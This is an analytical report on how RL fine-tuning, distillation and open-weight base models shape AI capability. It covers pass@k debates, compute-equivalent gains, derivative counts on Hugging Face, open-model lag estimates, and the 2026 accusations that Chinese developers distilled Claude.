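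Cursor reports that average performance and best-of-K performance, the best result among K attempts, both rose during Composer 2's reinforcement learning. It concludes that training improved the model's coverage of correct solutions and didn't just change how often it chose each one. This matters because Composer 2 is much larger than the models in most of these studies and works on long, realistic tasks. However, Cursor's discussion doesn't give a value for K, and when K is small, greater reliability alone can raise both figures. For example, if training raises the chance of solving a problem from 5% to 20% per attempt, the chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts (pass@8) rises from 34% to 83%, even though the model could already solve it before training.

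The same objection applies to *KARL* (2026), which describes agents trained to search for information. After three rounds of training, the agent scored higher with two attempts than its parent, GLM 4.5 Air, did with sixteen. Training could produce this result, which *KARL* presents as evidence of new capabilities, by making the agent more reliable on problems the parent already solves occasionally. For example, a parent that solves a problem 3% of the time has a 39% chance of at least one success in sixteen attempts, while a derivative that solves it 25% of the time has a 44% chance in two. Comparing the models at 256 attempts each would be more informative.

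In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test of tool use. They started with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained one copy by reinforcement learning and another by supervised fine-tuning, both on the same 200 problems. They then gave each model 64 attempts at three sets of 100 new problems. Problems in the hardest search set required two steps in order, such as finding a film's director and then looking up that person's nationality.

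On those two-step questions, the reinforcement-learning model solved five problems that the parent never solved and lost one that the parent had solved. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands ability on tasks that need a sequence of steps. Six changes are too few to establish this, because if gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. On mathematics problems without tools, which neither copy had trained on, the same model gained three and lost three, so a few results can change without any real change in ability. The evidence that reinforcement learning did better than supervised fine-tuning is stronger. The reinforcement-learning model solved nine two-step questions that the supervised fine-tuned model missed, and missed one that the other solved, a split that would happen by chance only about 2% of the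 time.

Chess lets researchers study this in more detail because software can check every move. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on human games, then trained them on puzzles with reinforcement learning. On easy puzzles, the reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out correct moves that the model had almost never played, but it also reinforced wrong moves. As a result, pass@1 rose, while pass@16 barely changed except in the smallest model.

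Two papers from November 2026 support the sceptical view. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633, and concludes that such training "does not expand" ability. The pass@64 scores correspond to solving 20 and then 19 problems out of 30, so the fall may be a single problem. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines models' internals and finds that reinforcement learning changed what they wrote but not how they internally represented errors in arithmetic reasoning.

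*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers the best explanation for the conflicting results. In controlled experiments, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only if pretraining had not covered the task heavily and the practice problems were at the edge of the model's ability. Less familiar tasks therefore leave more room for improvement, while standard mathematics and coding tests usually don't meet the first condition because pretraining data contain so much of both. This fits what Yue and colleagues found.

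Later work has narrowed the dispute but not settled it. On standard mathematics problems, ordinary reinforcement learning mainly makes models more reliable. It can probably add some ability on less familiar tasks and many-step tasks, but the measured gains are small. Most of the experiments used models with no more than 14 billion parameters and far less reinforcement learning than a leading laboratory can run, so they are weak evidence about the largest closed models.

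An assessor with access to both models can compare their results on each problem instead of relying on averages. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends counting the problems that the parent model solved but the trained model no longer solves. Counting both these losses and the gains is much more informative than measuring the net change, provided both models have had many attempts at each problem.

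### Compute-equivalent gain

A gain of ten points on a mathematics test is hard to compare with ten points on a programming test. Davidson and colleagues convert gains into a common unit, the amount of extra pretraining that would have produced the same improvement. They calculate this compute-equivalent gain in four steps:

1. Measure the score of a model pretrained with compute C.
2. Apply the improvement and measure the new score.
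3. Estimate the pretraining compute C′ that would reach the new score without the improvement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Toolformer, for example, is a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge, although GPT-3 was trained with about 20 times as much compute. The compute-equivalent gain on those tests was therefore more than 20. On translation, Toolformer showed no significant improvement even though it had a translation tool, so the gain there was about 1.

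| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Added training, as a share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | over 20 on some tests, about 1 on translation | about 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning to use a web browser (WebGPT) | over 13 on long-form questions | about 0.01% |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned technical data | about 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | about 10% |
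| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | about 10 | about 2.5% |
| Training to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | about 0.3% |

Davidson and colleagues made these estimates in 2023 using scores from other papers rather than running their own experiments, so many of the figures are lower bounds. They warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark doesn't make a model as useful overall as one with five times the pretraining, because extra pretraining usually helps with almost everything. The estimates for InstructGPT vary by test, so a figure is meaningless without the test's name.

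Epoch AI later applied the idea to reasoning training by asking how much more pretraining GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. Its *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that the gain from early reasoning models was equivalent to around ten times as much pretraining on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on two mathematics tests. The comparison is most useful if o1 was built on GPT-4o's base model, which OpenAI hasn't confirmed. o1 also spends more time reasoning before it answers, so the factor of ten includes the effects of both the training and the extra computation. Testing a reasoning model with its thinking turned off would help separate the two.

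A calculation for Composer 2 shows how sensitive the measure is. If each tenfold increase in pretraining adds s points to a score, a gain of G points has a compute-equivalent gain of

10^(G/s)

If s is 20 on every benchmark, which is a guess, Composer 2's gain would be equivalent to 18 times as much pretraining on CursorBench, 5 times on Terminal-Bench and 2.7 times on SWE-bench Multilingual. Using Moonshot's own score for Kimi K2.5 would reduce the SWE-bench Multilingual figure to 1.1. If s were 10 instead, the CursorBench figure would rise to about 340.

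Comparing the result with the compute used shows whether the later training was efficient. Cursor says Composer 2 took about four times as much total compute as its parent. If s is 20, the later training raised the CursorBench score more than extending pretraining with the same compute would have, but raised the SWE-bench Multilingual score less.

### Why the gain can't be divided cleanly

The gain from later training depends on the model that receives it, so Composer 2's CursorBench score can't reasonably be divided into 36.0 points from Moonshot and 25.3 from Cursor. Cursor's training might add more or less than 25.3 points to a different parent model.

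Cursor tested this on a smaller Qwen model. It trained three versions with small, medium and large amounts of continued pretraining, then gave all three the same brief supervised fine-tuning and the same reinforcement learning. The better a version predicted Cursor's code before reinforcement learning, the higher its reward after a fixed number of steps. Three versions of one model is a small sample, but Shen and colleagues found the same relationship in 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning on chess.

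Their results also show that better pretraining does more than give a model a head start. Over the part of training they studied, the score follows

R = R₀ + b × log₁₀(C/C₀)

where C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the score at a reference amount C₀, and b is the number of points added by each tenfold increase. Both R₀ and b were higher for models with more pretraining, so those models started ahead and also improved faster. Shen and colleagues saw the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text, using checkpoints with 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of pretraining.

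An invented example shows what this does to the division of credit:

| | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker base model | 20 | 30 |
| Stronger base model | 30 | 55 |

Moving from the weaker untrained model to the stronger trained one adds 35 points. If we count the better base model first, it adds 10 points and reinforcement learning adds 25. If we count reinforcement learning first, it adds 10 and the better base model adds 25. Both calculations are correct. Each improvement is worth 10 points alone, and the other 15 appear only when the two are combined:

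55 − 30 − 30 + 20 = 15

An assessor could give half of the 15 points to each side, but that would be a convention and not a measurement.

Sometimes the parent model determines whether later training works. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an *OctoThinker* experiment in which the same reinforcement-learning recipe greatly improved a Qwen model's reasoning but failed on a Llama model. The guide attributes the difference to habits such as self-correction, which the Qwen model already had. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) suggests choosing mid-training data to supply the skills that reinforcement learning will need. A laboratory that did this might see little change in benchmark scores at first, and the benefit would later appear as a gain from reinforcement learning.

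When choosing a parent model, Cursor compared Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. It ignored their scores on tests of coding agents, because reinforcement learning can change those scores drastically. Instead, it tested their knowledge of programming libraries, their ability to keep track of edits to a file, and how well they predicted Cursor's private code. Kimi K2.5 was best on knowledge, and DeepSeek V3.2 was best on the other two. Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 because its results were generally strong and it ran efficiently on Cursor's systems.

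Kimi K2.5's own score of 36.0 on CursorBench is therefore a poor measure of how much it contributed to Composer 2. A better test would be to give DeepSeek V3.2 the same training and see how far it fell short of Composer 2's 61.3, if at all. That would require repeating a very large training run, so an assessor will usually have to report the gain as a single figure for Cursor's training applied to Kimi K2.5.

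## How open-weight models change who drives progress

Cursor could compare three base models for Composer 2 because Moonshot, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek had each released a strong open-weight model. A company that can't pretrain its own model needs such releases to compete with the leading laboratories' coding models. It also needs good data in its own field and enough money and skill for the later training.

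The saving grows with the number of developers. If pretraining takes compute B, specialising the model takes M, and k developers each want their own version, working separately takes

k(B + M)

and sharing one published base takes

B + kM

With ten developers and M equal to a tenth of B, that is 11B against 2B.

Developers who adapt an open-weight model may save less on computing time than on the other work of training one. Epoch AI puts Kimi K2.5's training compute at 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the 6.1 × 10²⁴ estimated earlier from token counts. At 10¹⁵ operations per second per processor and an assumed $3 per processor-hour, renting the hardware would cost about $5 million, which plenty of start-ups could raise. It is harder to prepare trillions of tokens, pay for failed runs and hire people who can keep such a run stable, and developers who start from a published base model don't have to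 do any of this.

Where good open-weight base models are available, a leading product is much weaker evidence that its maker can pretrain. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a company that can pretrain has a 30% chance of releasing a near-frontier coding model, and a company that can't has a 1% chance. Seeing such a model then raises the odds that its maker can pretrain by a factor of 30. If open-weight base models raise the second company's chance to 10%, the factor falls to 3.

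### Counting the derivatives

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the family trees of the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face. One tree begins with IBM's Granite 3.1 and has 146 derivatives over five generations. Thirteen of Granite's 18 direct descendants are quantisations, copies that store the weights with fewer digits so that the model runs on smaller hardware. Only two of the 18 have descendants of their own. Some other lineages on the site run to nearly 40 generations.

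The trees include only parents that uploaders declared. Laufer and colleagues also found that a derivative's description is on average about half as long as its parent's, so an assessor tracing a long lineage can expect the later models to be the worst documented.

When someone downloads a model adapted from another model, the download can be credited to the maker of the adaptation or to the maker of the model it was based on. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) treats the two rules as equally valid and uses the second for some of its charts. The choice matters a great deal because three groups that mostly repackage other people's models accounted for more than 22% of downloads of recent models in the year to August 2025.

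*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) excludes such repackaged copies and counts a derivative only if it names one of about 1,500 well-known models as its parent and has more than five downloads. On this measure, Alibaba's Qwen family grew from 1% of new derivatives in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Meta's Llama peaked at 44% in August 2024 and fell to 11% by February 2026. Based on the two families' February 2026 shares, the effective number of sources is at most 2.05, however the remaining 20% is divided. This calculation treats Qwen as one source, although the family contains hundreds of models and several pretraining runs.

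Totals are harder to pin down than shares:

| Who counted | When | Qwen derivatives | Llama derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | mid-2025 | over 113,000 | 27,000 |
| Hugging Face | August 2026 | 151,448 | about 32,000 |
| Alibaba | August 2026 | over 300,000 | – |

The first row comes from Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's August 2026 figure and its statement that this is 4.7 times Llama's. Fortune (2026) reports Alibaba's figure, which is about twice Hugging Face's for the same month. A looser definition by Alibaba could explain the difference, since in mid-2025 more than 200,000 repositories carried a Qwen tag but only 113,000 used Qwen as a base.

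Even Hugging Face's own two figures don't fit together well. It reports 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026, or 38,000 to 45,000 in total. That is at least as many as the whole increase in its count since mid-2025, which leaves no growth for the second half of that year. Deleted models or a change in the counting rule may explain the mismatch, so it would be unwise to calculate a growth rate from these totals.

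### Adoption is not capability

When Laufer and colleagues took their snapshot, the most downloaded model on Hugging Face was a small classifier that detects explicit images. Small models also account for most downloads in Lambert and Brand's list, which contains only language models. About three-quarters of those downloads are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had as many downloads as all the models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, Zhipu AI and MiniMax combined.

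Small models are cheap to run and convenient for testing software. Longpre and colleagues cite vLLM, a program for running language models, whose automated tests repeatedly download a tiny model that hardly anyone uses. But a company can download a large model once and serve millions of customers from that copy.

Qwen dominates the derivative counts but does not lead in measures of actual use. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, DeepSeek processed 31.1% of open-model tokens in January 2026 and Xiaomi 27.2%, so Qwen came no higher than third. Longpre and colleagues distrust OpenRouter's data because its users and its selection of models are unrepresentative. Lambert and Brand use the data to check download counts and find that both show a broad shift towards Chinese models, though they differ on which company leads.

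Counting the models derived from a family helps show who depends on it, but is a poor way to judge who has the best model. Developers often choose a parent model because it comes in a convenient size, has a permissive licence or works with familiar tools. Moonshot has far fewer downloads than Alibaba, yet its Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 150.2 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max. Both came out on 20 April 2026.

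### National models with foreign parents

On 17 March 2026 the Japanese internet company Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0. Rakuten (2026) called it Japan's largest high-performance AI model, developed under GENIAC, a government programme that subsidises computing for AI developers. The announcement did not name the base model. Coinlive reports that Rakuten described the model only as building on the work of the open-source community, and that users then found "deepseek_v3" in its configuration file.

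RakutenAI-3.0 very likely descends from DeepSeek-V3, whose weights are free to download. The model card for a compressed copy, *RakutenAI-3.0-NVFP4*, lists DeepSeek-V3's architecture, including its 256 selectable experts. The total size of 671 billion parameters, the number of active parameters and the context length also match, and a company that had trained a model this large from scratch would have every reason to announce it. Matching shapes don't prove descent, as OpenLLaMA and Llama showed, but a comparison of the weights could confirm it.

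Critics objected mainly to Rakuten's failure to credit the model it had built on. KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, quotes a Japanese AI researcher who pointed out that Rakuten had openly credited Mistral's model as the parent of its earlier RakutenAI-7B. Critics considered the omission worse because public money was involved.

Other national projects include the parent model in the name. The Tokyo company Abeja called its Japanese model ABEJA-Qwen2.5-32b-Japanese. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, makes the Sea-Lion models for South-East Asian languages and named one of them Qwen-SEA-LION-v4. It trained the first Sea-Lion models from scratch at a small scale, then built later ones on Llama and Google's Gemma before turning to Qwen.

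These models may serve Japanese or Indonesian speakers better than the base models they were built on, which is a real contribution. But they are not evidence that Japan or Singapore has an organisation able to pretrain a competitive base model, the ability that South Korea's contest was meant to secure. AI Singapore changed Sea-Lion's base-model supplier more than once while keeping its own data and knowledge of the region's languages, which shows how replaceable a base model can be.

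Statistics by country can hide the role of either the original developer or the fine-tuner. Lambert and Brand assign 70% of new derivatives in February 2026 to China, but they classify each derivative by the developer of its parent model, so an American company's fine-tune of Qwen counts as Chinese. Classifying models by their final developer would make Rakuten AI 3.0 count as purely Japanese.

### How far open-weight models trail

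In 2026, most estimates put open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier. If the lag were years, their derivatives would rarely matter there. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several of these estimates. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, covers hacking skills. *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an article by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) for the research company SemiAnalysis, compares models on the leading benchmarks of each period.

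| Source and date | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Many benchmarks combined | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4–5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | about 7 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Coding, research and office tasks | 4.8–6 months |
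| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking benchmarks combined | 6–7 months |

The usual calculation looks backwards. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, defines it as

lag = D − T

where D is the open model's release date and T is the first date on which any closed model scored at least as high. By this measure Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in June 2026, because it matched GPT-5.4. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was still 9 points ahead of it on the same index, with 60 points against 51.

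Kimi K2.6 illustrates the difference between a lag in months and a gap in points. Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed K2.6's score of 151.6 on 18 November 2025, so the lag was at least five months when K2.6 was released. GPT-5.4 Pro was 6.1 points ahead at that time. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to 7.8 points while K2.6's lag stayed the same.

By Epoch AI's averages for 2026, open models trail closed models by four months and 8 points. These figures seem inconsistent, because at Epoch AI's estimated rate of 14 points a year, closed models would take nearly seven months to gain 8 points. The mismatch may arise because a jump by a closed model widens the point gap immediately, while the time lag grows only as time passes without an open model catching up.

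The 8-point gap also can't be compared with the 7-point gap in Epoch AI's earlier analysis, because the index's scale has changed. Epoch AI described the 7 points as similar to the distance between o3 and GPT-5, but those models are only 2.7 points apart in the newer edition. The gap in months is therefore the better guide to the trend.

The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's interval for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. Taken literally, that interval means K2.6 could have been more than eight months behind or in the lead, though some of the uncertainty probably affects all the models alike and cancels out in a comparison.

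### What AISI and SemiAnalysis measured

AISI's lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model five months older.

The higher figure comes from simulated company networks. In one of them, an attacker has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released a little less than seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best closed model of its time. AISI has fewer of these networks than short tasks and treats the comparison as weaker evidence. It also can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked the hacking skill or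 because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the lag appeared to be shrinking. But AISI warned that open models had yet to match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Epoch AI's October estimate of 6 to 7 months for the newer GLM-5.3 suggests the warning was justified, although Epoch AI used different tests. The Decoder reports a similar result for Moonshot's Kimi K3, which beat GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American evaluation but was far behind the leading American models at turning browser flaws into working attacks.

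Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and ask how long open models took to match the closed model that began each one. They argue that this time has halved from one era to the next.

| Era | First closed model | First open model to match it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | about 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 months |
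| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |

Three eras allow only two comparisons of how long open models took to catch up, and the second depends on which model starts the last era. Cloutier and colleagues start it with Opus 4.5 because it worked better in practice, although GPT-5.2 came out 17 days later and scored higher on the tests they chose. Open models took six months to match GPT-5.2. With that figure, catch-up time fell by 29% between the last two eras instead of halving. The researchers also chose the eras and benchmarks with hindsight, so they could have drawn the boundaries where the trend looked cleanest.

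Release dates can understate the closed laboratories' lead, because a laboratory may hold back a finished model for safety testing. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it, and they estimate a delay of about 114 days for Claude Mythos. Benchmarks may also overstate how capable open models are. Cloutier and colleagues prefer Claude Fable 5 for their own daily work, even though Kimi K3 may score higher on their combined measure.

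### Short lags and imitation

A lag of a few months doesn't show how the follower caught up. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a closed laboratory makes an advance, others work out how, and open models then reproduce it. The 26 record-setting models counted earlier fit that account, since all came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and none was open-weight.

How much later a capability would have arrived without the leading developer depends on whether the follower relied on the leader's work. Suppose a closed model reaches some level in January and an open one reaches it in May. If the open model's developer was working independently, the world would have waited four months longer without the leader. The wait could have been much longer if the developer was copying the leader's approach or training on its outputs. A shorter lag therefore suggests the leader was less important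 if the follower worked independently, but it may only mean faster copying if the follower did not.

Even if open-weight developers stayed four months behind the frontier indefinitely, they would still determine when a capability becomes available to people who want to run it privately, modify it or remove its safeguards. They also affect its price. AISI estimated that one of its long simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model made less progress.

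### Base makers, adapters and published methods

The case for crediting developers of base models is that everyone downstream depends on them. One test of this is how much would have been lost if a particular developer had not published its model. In a hypothetical example, a company's coding product would score 61 with base model X, 58 with base model Y and 20 with no published base model. Without X, the company would use Y and lose 3 points. Losing Y alone would make no difference, but losing both would lower the score by 41 points.

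So base makers can be indispensable as a group while each one is nearly replaceable. Composer 2 looks like an example, because DeepSeek V3.2 was a close alternative to Kimi K2.5. Moonshot still deserves credit for the weights Cursor used, but Composer 2 is weak evidence that Cursor needed Moonshot to build a good coding model.

The case for crediting companies that adapt open-weight models is strongest when they supply most of the compute and most of the gain. Cursor says it supplied most of the compute behind Composer 2, which scored far higher on Cursor's own benchmark than Kimi K2.5, the Moonshot model it was built on. But Moonshot was also improving its models, and Kimi K2.6, released 12 weeks after K2.5, scored 3.4 points higher on Epoch AI's index. Some of Composer 2's gain might therefore have arrived soon without Cursor, though probably not the part that came from training on Cursor's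 own tools.

Few groups that adapt open-weight models do nearly as much as Cursor claims to have done. Most models derived directly from Granite 3.1 only store the same weights in a smaller form, and light fine-tunes such as Arete-27B add almost no compute. If one group that repackages models stopped, another could make the same files within days. These groups help users who couldn't otherwise run the model, but they don't advance the capability frontier.

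Developers who adapt open-weight models also differ in what they share. Cursor keeps Composer 2's weights private, so other developers can learn from its technical report but can't build on the model. If a developer publishes its adapted weights, others can build on them.

A third view is that published methods deserve credit even when nobody reuses the weights. DeepSeek introduced GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm described earlier, which doesn't need the second large network that an older standard method uses to estimate how well an attempt is going. Moonshot trained Kimi K2's weights itself but modelled the architecture closely on DeepSeek-V3. Microsoft AI took designs from Google and Nvidia. These contributions don't appear in counts of derivative models, and a count of independent base models rightly includes Moonshot and Microsoft but doesn't show what they borrowed.

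The effect of publishing a method is harder to judge. Developers had other algorithms before GRPO, so without it reinforcement learning would probably have been more expensive for a while but still possible. Several teams may also be close to the same idea, in which case the first to publish brings it forward by only a few months. A developer can also influence others without publishing its method, as happened with o1.

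Open-weight models don't change who can pretrain. But credit for the latest gain can go to a developer who adapted an existing model, while the developers of several base models share credit for making a whole class of products possible. A list of contributors should name the people whose methods others copied and cite evidence of the copying.

### If the releases stop

Developers who adapt open models would keep the parent models they had already downloaded, but those would soon fall behind. If closed models continued to gain 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a published base model that is 8 points behind today would be 22 behind in a year. Further training could recover part of that, but the reinforcement learning experiments suggest that a weaker parent model also limits how much later training can add.

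Llama is a partial precedent for what could happen if Alibaba stopped publishing weights. Meta's share of new derivatives fell by three-quarters in 18 months, and in April 2026 the company released its Muse Spark model without publishing the weights. Developers who adapt open models were able to move to Qwen because Alibaba was publishing good models in many sizes. A similar retreat by Alibaba would affect a larger share of these developers. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu AI also publish strong models, but most are too large for a small developer to train or run easily.

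Alibaba already keeps some of its models closed. Epoch AI's table lists Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through a paid interface. A forecaster should watch which models a company publishes as well as how many, since the number of open releases can keep rising while its best models stay closed.

Adapters are also less able to replace a supplier that publishes weights without the training data and recipe, because they can modify the model but can't reproduce it. Longpre and colleagues found that models with available training data fell from 79% of downloads in 2022 to about 39% in 2025.

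A company that adapts other developers' base models can start training its own. In June 2026, Cursor announced that it was training a model from scratch with SpaceX, which had recently bought Cursor's parent company, Anysphere. According to The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform*, one of Cursor's founders expected to release the model within weeks. He described it as similar in size to Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's GPT models, useful beyond programming, and trained with 10 to 20 times as much compute as earlier Cursor models.

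If the comparison is with Cursor's own share of Composer 2.5's training, about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the new model's training compute would be between 3.5 × 10²⁶ and 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is within that range. The calculation relies on an announcement made before training had finished, and on Cursor's unverified claim that it accounted for 85% of Composer 2.5's compute, with all the training behind Kimi K2.5 making up the other 15%. To count the model as a competitive new base, an assessor would need its scores after release and some evidence of how Cursor and SpaceX trained it.

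Even then, the number of organisations able to pretrain might not go up. SpaceX owns xAI, which already trains the Grok models from scratch, so Cursor and xAI would count as one organisation. The new model could appear under a Cursor, SpaceX or Grok name, so an assessor would have to follow the training run instead of the brand. The project shows that a company's reliance on someone else's weights in March does not reliably predict what it will attempt by June, particularly if a richer company buys it in between.

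## Models trained on another model's outputs

In February 2026, a month before Cursor released Composer 2, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused Moonshot of secretly using answers from Anthropic's model, Claude, to improve its own models. Anthropic did not say which Kimi models had benefited. If Kimi K2.5 was one of them, some of Composer 2's programming skill came indirectly from Claude, although none of its weights did.

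Distillation doesn't copy weights, so a model trained from scratch can pass every weight-based test of independence even if some of its ability came from a teacher model.

### From a teacher's answers to a trained student

Distilling from text usually takes five steps:

1. The developer collects prompts in the field the student should learn, such as software faults to repair.
2. The teacher answers each prompt, often several times, with its reasoning written out if the teacher shows it.
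3. Software discards the bad answers, for example by running the code or checking the final number.
4. The student learns to predict the remaining answers token by token, as in any supervised fine-tuning.
5. The developer often continues with reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts.

Because of the third step, the student can train on better work than the teacher usually produces. If a teacher solves a problem 40% of the time, the probability of at least one correct solution in eight attempts is 1 − 0.6⁸, or about 98%. The student trains only on the correct solutions.

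A developer that controls the teacher can transfer more. It can train the student to match the teacher's whole probability distribution at each position by minimising

L = −(q₁ ln p₁ + q₂ ln p₂ + … + qᵥ ln pᵥ)

where v is the size of the vocabulary, each q is the teacher's probability for a token and each p is the student's. Suppose the teacher gives three possible next tokens 60%, 30% and 10%. The student learns all three numbers at once from the distribution, whereas a written answer contains only one of the tokens. Companies that sell access to closed models don't hand out full distributions, so a rival has to work from text.

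A teacher model can also grade the student model's answers, in which case the student's training data may contain no text written by the teacher. Anthropic claims that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric to provide the reward for reinforcement learning.

### Whose model is the teacher?

Most distillation is uncontroversial. Anthropic notes that frontier laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, and Alibaba did this for its smaller Qwen3 models. The ability stays within one company, so the only risk for an assessor is counting the teacher and student models as separate achievements.

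A developer may also have permission to train on the outputs of someone else's open-weight model. DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows distillation, and DeepSeek itself used R1's outputs to train six smaller models built on Qwen and Llama. The Llama versions are therefore American base models trained on reasoning generated by a Chinese model.

The disputed cases involve a rival's closed model. Anthropic's terms forbid the use it complains of, and it doesn't offer Claude commercially in China. The Indian Express notes that distillation isn't illegal in itself, and experts told the newspaper the charges were serious but hard to verify without clear legal definitions. Companies outside China face the question too. Elon Musk answered "Partly" when asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, according to *Western startups, sovereign-AI projects such as Singapore’s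 Qwen-based SEA-LION variant* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an essay Hetzscholdt credits to Claude.

Permission to train on another model's outputs matters legally, and it affects access because the owner of a closed teacher model can cut it off. It doesn't affect how much the student model learns, so an assessor judging what a developer achieved by itself should treat permitted and disputed teachers alike.

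### The accusations of 2026

In a February post, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) widened the accusation to seven Chinese developers, alleging that they reached Claude through false identities, stolen credentials and resold access. Anthropic counts one request and its answer as an "exchange".

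| Developer | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu AI | – | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
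| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count | – |

The seventh developer, SenseTime, allegedly bought transcripts from resellers. The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor way to rank the developers. DeepSeek's count averages about 860,000 exchanges a day, compared with about 250,000 for Moonshot if Moonshot's count covers all 92 days.

Not every exchange is a training example. Anthropic writes that Zhipu used most of its traffic to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and that Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary engineering work on its models. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as their own, with Moonshot forwarding almost 300,000 requests in ten days. If that is true, anyone who benchmarked Kimi through Moonshot's own service may have measured Claude instead. Running the downloaded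 weights avoids this problem.

The American government made similar charges. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, accused actors based mainly in China in an April memo, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July he alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, as Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six companies. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. Their list includes StepFun but not Xiaomi or SenseTime.

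Anthropic's September report gives little support to the specific charge about Fable 5. According to the report, the Chinese campaigns targeted the older Opus models. The only attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu, which gave up. The release dates also limit what Moonshot could have gained from Fable. Fable 5 came out in June and Kimi K3 in July, so Fable's answers could have entered only the last weeks of K3's training.

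### The replies

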